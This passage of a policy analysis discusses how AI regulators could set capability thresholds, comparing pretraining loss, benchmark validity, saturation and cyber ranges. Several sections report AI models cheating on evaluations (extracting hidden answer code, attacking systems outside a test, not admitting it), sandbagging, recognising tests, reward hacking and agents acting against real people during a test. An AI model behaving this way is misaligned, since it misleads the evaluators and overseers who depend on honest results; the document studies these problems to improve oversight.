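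| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences seem to matter a lot. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence. Loss also has practical advantages over other triggers. It falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, a gain that a compute threshold misses. Unlike many benchmarks, it hasn't saturated. And a developer knows it at the end of pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent or reached any users.

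Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers could move to the next limit. Pachocki leaves the industry to agree on the number for the first limit.

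This differs from most company thresholds, which name a dangerous ability and the safeguards for it. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. But he expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well in that range, and models to get better at noticing tests. If he is right, it makes sense to improve monitoring before going further, even without knowing the specific dangers.

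A threshold based on loss is weak because nobody knows which loss is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, responded that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This unpredictability could be a reason to stop early, but it also leaves little basis for choosing 0.70 over 0.72 or 0.65.

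Developers may not have long to choose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

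The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced the curve's shape, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published values may not correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern, but they matter for a rule based on speed. If Anterola and colleagues' rule used loss instead of the ECI, with 2022–2025 as the baseline, OpenAI would probably have crossed the threshold in 2026. On capability scores, Anthropic's progress was only about twice as fast as before. The figures come from different companies, but a sevenfold acceleration on one measure and a twofold acceleration on another should make regulators cautious about putting either measure into law.

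### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most obvious limitation of loss is that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table below shows some of Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability scores come from the same Anthropic index as those for Mythos Preview.

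| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, which is more than a year of progress at Anthropic's 2024 pace. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

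A developer could also worsen a model's measured performance without making the model weaker, for example by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. In an extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet could still do everything else very well. Real evasion would be subtler, and a regulator would need access to the training process to detect it.

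Kaplan also worries that if a limit stopped developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained by rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the wait finding better pretraining methods. Capabilities might then jump when the limit was lifted.

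A common limit would also need a common scale, which doesn't exist yet. Each company tests its models on its own code, so, according to Kaplan, outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the values themselves. Differences between tokenizers make comparison even harder. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. A simple per-token measure would therefore make them look closer to the limit than OpenAI's models, even if both predicted the same text equally well.

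That part seems fixable. Researchers can adjust for the tokenizer, for instance by measuring loss per character. An outside body could also keep a private set of texts and test every company's models on it. It would have to replace the texts regularly, and companies would have to let it test unreleased models.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

A limit that misses reinforcement learning could still slow development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate by how much, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained base, adjusted for tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that loss and the model's release date.

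Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open reasoning models. About 52% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued with loss held constant. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material. This partly answers another of Ord's concerns, that OpenAI's use of code exaggerates the gains of newer models, which train more on code.

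If the same is true of the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers who can't improve pretraining would move their researchers and computing power to other methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile if it gave people time to improve monitoring. But a limit on loss alone wouldn't provide the "stopping point" that Pachocki called for in an MIT Technology Review interview, cited in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

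### What the two companies would measure instead

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan also mentions evaluators embedded in AI companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays on common limits proposes outside checks.

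Both sides want companies to share data that they used to keep secret, and both want development to depend on whether people can still oversee it. They mainly disagree about how much a limit should rely on loss. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", and Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that loss can't be the only limit.

Kaplan's measures have problems too. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the effect of AI on research, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring is closer to the real worry than loss, but a model that is good at evasion might hide that ability during the test. Loss is probably harder for the model to fake, since it is measured on simple text prediction before the later training that teaches the model to pursue goals. It would therefore be useful to track both and to investigate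 when their results conflict.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, also proposed a limit relative to human ability on November 30. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), and reported that the suggested yardstick was Pachocki's perplexity measure.

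Perplexity seems a poor fit for comparing models with people. It can show that one model predicts code better than another, but people don't write software by assigning probabilities to tokens, so no point on the scale obviously corresponds to a skilled programmer. Benchmarks that people have also taken would provide a more natural comparison. But a model may be far better than any human at mathematics and worse than a competent office worker at some everyday task, so developers would still have to agree on which tasks count and which people to compare it with.

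## When is a benchmark valid enough to carry a threshold?

Cyber ranges, capability indices and pretraining loss each give a regulator a number. Before that number can trigger legal duties, someone has to show that it measures what the law assumes it measures. Threshold proposals often ask for an accepted or "validated" benchmark, but Murray et al. and Hobbhahn et al., among others, judge this partly by citations.

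*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks and concluded that regulators cannot rely on citation counts alone to decide which benchmarks to trust. Some benchmarks became standard because their makers released them alongside an AI model that turned out to be popular.

It would make more sense to call a benchmark validated for a legal threshold if good evidence supports the specific conclusion that regulators must draw from a score. A biology quiz might rank models well and still be a poor guide to whether a novice could grow a virus with a model's help. It would then be valid for comparing models' knowledge but not for triggering biosecurity duties. A regulator would need to check whether the test measures the ability it is named after, whether scores predict what happens outside the test, whether independent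 teams get the same result, and whether the test covers the danger the law is meant to address.

### Does the test measure the right ability?

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers can't measure an ability such as reasoning directly, so they infer it from performance on tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a hacking test ranks models in the same order as a law exam does, it probably measures general ability more than hacking skill.

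*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied something like the second check to safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, as Hobbhahn and colleagues later did, to calculate a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement in everyday situations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. These correlations are about as high as the one between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score on ETHICS and present this as progress on safety, which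 Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

They also tested WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its correlation with general ability was between 0.81 and 0.88, depending on the subject. This is unsurprising, because a model that knows more science usually knows more dangerous science too. WMDP can still be useful, but a threshold on it would flag many of the same models as a threshold on general ability, so a regulator shouldn't treat the two results as independent evidence. The correlation might be weaker among today's leading models, because the study included everything from tiny models to the best open ones of early 2024, and a high correlation is more likely when models differ that much.

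Most benchmark makers don't check validity this carefully. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can lower a model's score even when its answer is otherwise correct.

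These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies and government institutes released without a conference paper, including most of the cyber tests discussed above. Even so, a regulator that picks a benchmark from the research literature should expect to do much of the validation itself.

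### Does the score predict what happens outside the test?

Eriksson and colleagues cite a medical example of how a good score can mislead. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was highly accurate. But most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to look for the drain. When the researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The model was worst at finding untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

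A test of dangerous abilities could fail in the same way. A model might do well on hacking puzzles because they resemble published ones, then struggle with a company's untidy network. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% of the papers compared results with a more realistic setting. For most of the others, it is unclear how well scores predict anything outside the test.

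The most useful evidence for a biological threshold would come from giving each of several groups of novices a model with a different benchmark score, and measuring how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory protocol. If the groups with higher-scoring models did much better, researchers could use the benchmark instead of the expensive trial to assess new models. They would still need to repeat the trial occasionally, because the relationship may not hold for newer models. Murray and colleagues' plan to predict the results of an uplift study would be a step toward this kind of evidence.

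### Do independent teams get the same result?

A company facing new duties because of a benchmark score will want to know whether another laboratory would have got the same score, which is often hard to check. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten had repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

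Even with the same data, a score can depend heavily on the scoring rules. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person if the model can complete it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were more than 100 tasks, and that they take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

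| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a law had set a threshold at 50 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. There is a case for each rule. Cheating is not the skill the task was meant to test, so counting it as success overstates ability. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate ability.

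METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That seems a sensible way to reach an expert judgement, but it would be harder to defend in court if the law named the time horizon as the test.

### Does the test cover the danger?

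A reliable test may still miss the danger that a law is meant to address. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their legal duties. The Code lists model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. They gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to label each question with the listed capabilities and tendencies it tests.

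| Capability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The last three capabilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of AI. By contrast, Gemini labeled more than 100,000 questions as relevant to a model's tendency to make things up.

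Gemini's labels may be unreliable. Prandi and colleagues compared them with human experts' labels on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. These scores are good but mostly reflect the common categories. If Gemini's count of 31 cyberattack questions is right, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them, so the check can't show whether Gemini would recognise a rare question about hacking or evading oversight. Gemini also labelled 6,649 questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, as testing whether a model can handle images or other media, although Prandi and colleagues say most of them only describe such media in words.

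The zeros are probably still close to the truth, because the six benchmarks mostly contain exam questions, common-sense puzzles and tests of social bias, and none was written to test whether a model can escape oversight. But the choice of benchmarks also limits what a regulator can conclude from the study. MMLU alone accounts for 59% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which is relevant to automating AI research, and a SecureBio test that OpenAI and Anthropic both report using. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidentially. So the study is good evidence that popular general benchmarks miss these dangers, but not that suitable tests are lacking.

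Counting questions is also a poor way to measure coverage. One cyber range can reveal more about hacking ability than thousands of quiz questions. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they count questions about factual errors and bias, and only 0.3% test manipulation directly. A regulator would do better to trace the steps that lead to a particular harm, as in a risk model, and check that it has a good test for each important step.

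### How scores go wrong when they have consequences

A benchmark that passes all these checks may become less valid once a law depends on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, draw on 373 studies to argue that many failures in AI testing and AI safety share this pattern, though they don't claim a single cause. For a threshold, the direction of the error matters, because scores that are too high lead to false alarms and scores that are too low lead to missed dangers.

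Test questions that leak into a model's training data can raise its score. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before September 5, 2021, but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Questions can leak without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on much of the internet. A later study of 30 models found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Because of the risk of leaks, OpenAI also tested Astra on newer software flaws.

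Undetected cheating by the model also raises scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in the institute's cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the test, including the one they were running on. The models did not reliably admit what they had done when asked. More capable models didn't cheat more often, but AISI worries that their cheating could be harder to detect.

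Weak elicitation, or too little effort to bring out a model's full ability, lowers scores. It may be the easiest way for a developer to stay below a threshold, because the developer can use a basic prompt, provide few tools and stop early without deceiving anyone. Even honest testers can get this wrong, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which repeated attempts showed that models could do tasks they usually failed, so a single attempt would have missed the ability.

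Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Eriksson and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities without doing worse on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities or to reach a chosen score. A dishonest developer could therefore advertise excellent results in mathematics and coding while keeping its model just below a threshold for biology. There is no evidence here that any major company has done this, but legal thresholds would give companies a stronger motive to do so.

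### Models that recognise a test

A model could also underperform without its developer's knowledge if it recognised a test and had some reason to hide its abilities. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests, using transcripts from 413 test sessions and 333 real uses, and questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

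This is closer to an upper limit on how often models recognise tests in practice, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. They didn't measure whether recognition changed the models' behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that recognising tests lets some models appear less dangerous, including by underperforming on capability tests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. That is somewhat reassuring, although a model may recognise a test without saying so.

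*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Test awareness is probably a bigger problem for alignment tests than for capability tests. A model can pass an alignment test by behaving well when it thinks someone is watching, but on a capability test it would have to deliberately fail at something it can do. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to, which suggests that leading models are able to do this but doesn't show that they do it unprompted.

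### Making scores harder to game

Hidden test questions are the most obvious protection against leaks. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions back and checking whether models do worse on them than on the public ones. A large gap would suggest a model had memorised answers. But outsiders can't check the quality of questions they can't see. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting a second laboratory examine the hidden questions in confidence.

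Regulators should also rerun important tests themselves, or pay someone independent to do so. This would catch a developer that used weak prompts or reported only its best or worst runs. The testers would need the right to publish what they find and access to the model without its safeguards. METR had such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had to approve its report and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

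Fixed budgets, like the one in Anterola and colleagues' cyber rule, help against weak elicitation, but fixing the exact prompts as well would be a mistake. When Li and colleagues asked every model the same questions, some scored up to 0.08 lower than they did with questions chosen for them. A regulator could instead fix the amount of effort and let testers adapt the prompts to each model.

A high score needs checking too. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and uses a language model to help look for cheating. It warns that pressure to test quickly could make this review difficult. The threshold rule should also state in advance how to count a run in which the model cheated, so that nobody can decide this after seeing which side of the threshold the model lands on.

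Sandbagging is harder to catch by testing alone. Given the strong correlation that Ren and colleagues found, one warning sign would be a model that does much worse on dangerous topics than its general ability predicts. There could be an innocent explanation, such as the developer removing hazardous material from the training data, so the gap should prompt questions rather than an automatic penalty. Access to a model's internals may also help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users.

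If a company trains its model to fail tests, some of its staff will probably know. Protected channels for whistleblowers could uncover deception that no outside test would find, especially if the company faced large penalties for it. Whistleblowers couldn't help if the model was hiding its abilities from the company as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) says that current models are unlikely to evade even basic monitoring for hidden abilities, but that such monitoring is fragile.

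### False alarms and missed dangers

No precautions will make a test perfect, so a regulator has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. The test would miss one dangerous model. It would flag the other nine along with nine harmless ones, so it would be wrong about half of the models it flagged, even though it sounds fairly accurate.

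Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged model. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

The table uses invented costs to show how much this depends on the response. It assumes that either response would prevent the harm if the model was dangerous.

| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | Minimum *p* if a missed danger costs $1 billion | Minimum *p* if it costs $100 billion |
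|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed examination | $20 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| Ban | $3 billion | 75% | 3% |

In the example, a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If missing a dangerous model costs $1 billion, that chance easily justifies a detailed examination but not a ban. The examination might raise the estimate to 90%, which would justify a ban, or lower it enough to clear the model. An unflagged model has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous, so it wouldn't need an examination.

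The case for waiting is much weaker if the harm could be catastrophic. If the harm were $100 billion, the score alone would justify a ban, and even unflagged models would be worth examining. But a regulator could get most of a ban's protection by delaying release while it examines the model, and the developer would lose weeks or months instead of the whole product. This works only if the examination is reasonably quick and the model is secure in the meantime, since a model can be stolen, or do damage inside the company, before its release.

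Regulators may also feel more pressure to avoid false alarms than missed dangers. A developer whose harmless model is held up knows what it has lost and can hire lawyers to argue its case, while the people a dangerous model might harm usually don't know that a test missed the danger.

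## How should a threshold change when models and tests change?

Even a valid test becomes less useful over time, and the danger it is meant to measure can change. A regulator can respond by replacing the test, moving the threshold, or changing the duties that apply above it. Replacing the test should leave the same models above the threshold. Moving the threshold changes which models the rules cover, and changing the duties changes what the developers of those models must do. Regulators need to treat these as separate decisions, because changing the test can accidentally move the threshold.

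### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error that comes from asking a limited number of questions:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

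saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two models tie, and near 0 if the gap between them is much larger than the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or more. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on a new benchmark lasting two years.

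The exact count depends on the formula's settings. To stop a few huge benchmarks from distorting the results, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, it would be practically zero. When they tried other settings, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but fewer than half kept the same label. They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated. The formula partly guarantees this, since more questions mean less error, but larger tests are still worth using because they can detect smaller differences.

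Saturation is mainly a problem for relative thresholds, which have to pick out the leading models. An absolute threshold only has to separate models just below it from those just above. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 99% can still show whether a smaller model has reached 60%, just as eyesight tests for drivers are still useful even though most people pass them.

### Hidden, rotating and adaptive questions

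Changing a test's questions regularly can make it last longer. Ulurmak and Kurban describe how LiveBench draws on recent sources to limit leaks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden sets of questions and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. Hiding questions may not be enough, since the four private benchmarks in their study were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Four is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because a model can become good enough to work out answers it hasn't memorised. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of a similar age.

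Adaptive tests choose each question based on the answers so far, as some university admissions exams do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but apply it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks:

1. Use earlier models' results (from 102 models in their study) to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.
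2. Ask the new model a question and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Pick the unused question that would reveal the most about a model of that ability.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

The amount a question reveals is:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the curve relating a model's ability to its chance of answering a question correctly has a slope parameter of 1. The question provides 0.25 units of information if the model has a 50% chance of getting it right, and about 0.01 if the model has a 99% chance. One question of suitable difficulty can therefore provide as much information as about 25 very easy ones.

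Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks with six models, testing each model repeatedly during training. In the table, ranking error is the distance between a model's predicted and actual rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much scores vary from one stage of training to the next. Lower is better for both.

| Questions per benchmark | Ranking error, random | Ranking error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
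|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, adaptive selection beat random selection on both measures with a fiftieth of the questions. In the table's averages, ten adaptive questions did almost as well as 500 random ones. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, because these tend to separate strong and weak models poorly. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

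A regulator could adapt the method by choosing the questions that best distinguish models near the threshold, and by stopping the test early when a model is clearly above or below it. The regulator would need a large pool of questions, because the test always starts with the same question and a developer could learn the ones that come up often.

The method works least well for models that are better than all their predecessors. It assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model has answered correctly, so it can't measure how far ahead a new model is. Hofmann and colleagues therefore say that the difficulty estimates need regular updates. They also tested mostly small models, so the savings might differ for frontier models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks. This requires more care because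 Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single trait describes safety results poorly.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When a new test replaces an old one, someone has to run both on the same models to find out what score on the new test matches the old threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent software flaws. If a law had set the threshold at 50% on the original and kept that number for the new version, Astra would have fallen below it, even though OpenAI rated the model Critical.

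To find the right number, a regulator can test several models that score near the old threshold, using the same tools and budget for both tests. Suppose the old threshold was 60%, and four models got these invented results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 21% |
| B | 58% | 27% |
| C | 64% | 33% |
| D | 70% | 41% |

The old threshold lies a third of the way from B's score to C's, so the equivalent on the new test is about 29%. Astra's scores would not have helped here, because it scored 100% on the old test, which doesn't show how far above the threshold it was.

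Leaked questions can distort the link between the old and new tests. If models B and C had memorised some of the old answers, their scores on the old test would overstate their ability. The regulator would then match 60% on the old test to too low a score on the new one, accidentally making the rules stricter. Models that finished training before the leak are a safer choice, so regulators should keep access to old models after developers have retired them.

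Small errors also build up. If each link is off by about 2 percentage points in a random direction, the typical error after four replacements is 4 points. A regulator that replaced its tests every six months would reach that error in two years. It could limit the drift by retesting the original reference model on each new test that is still easy enough for that model.

### What the UK's cyber ranges would have required

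The table below shows how quickly models overtook the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026.

| Month | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (small company network) | Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Cooling Tower (includes industrial systems) | Mythos Preview did not complete it |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts |
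| May | Cooling Tower | The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The April results come from AISI, and the May results come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The December counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt.

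Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build the range, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The range was easier than some real targets because it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

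Anterola and colleagues proposed setting the floor at any completion of The Last Ones, and that floor would still have worked after these changes. The range can no longer rank the leading models, but it can still show whether another model has reached the level that Mythos Preview reached in April. The regulator would have needed to preserve an exact copy of the range and keep the solution out of training data. It would also have needed a harder range for a higher threshold, because The Last Ones can't distinguish a model that can break into only weakly defended networks from one that can also break into hardened ones.

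Replacing The Last Ones with Zero Energy would have been a serious mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, so it would have fallen below a threshold of "any completion" even though OpenAI had rated it High for cybersecurity. The change would have looked like a routine update, because the rule's wording could have stayed the same. Zero Energy should instead mark a second, higher threshold, with the old one still in force.

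The harder range would also have had to be ready sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. To finish a five-month project by then, AISI would have had to start by early April, before Mythos Preview came out. A regulator that waits for models to beat one test before commissioning the next will probably be too late.

The law would also have needed a plan for when the test was unavailable. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during a test, an incident reported in August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most testing could resume around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. If the law had required one of the paused tests before release, it would have had to block the model, allow its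 release without the test or accept another laboratory's result. The new internet limits may affect scores, so AISI would need to retest some older models before comparing results from before and after the pause.

### A threshold that follows the leading models

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the EU update its benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. They would place each new threshold between the least capable model in the "most advanced" group and the most capable model outside it. Someone must therefore first decide which models belong to the group. The threshold then reflects that decision and can be used to classify models released before the next update.

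As the leading models improve, the threshold rises and some older models drop out. Suppose the rules cover every model within 10 points of the best one on some capability index, and a model called Delta scores 150:

| | Best model | Threshold | Delta | Do the rules cover Delta? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 155 | 145 | 150 | Yes |
| July | 162 | 152 | 150 | No |

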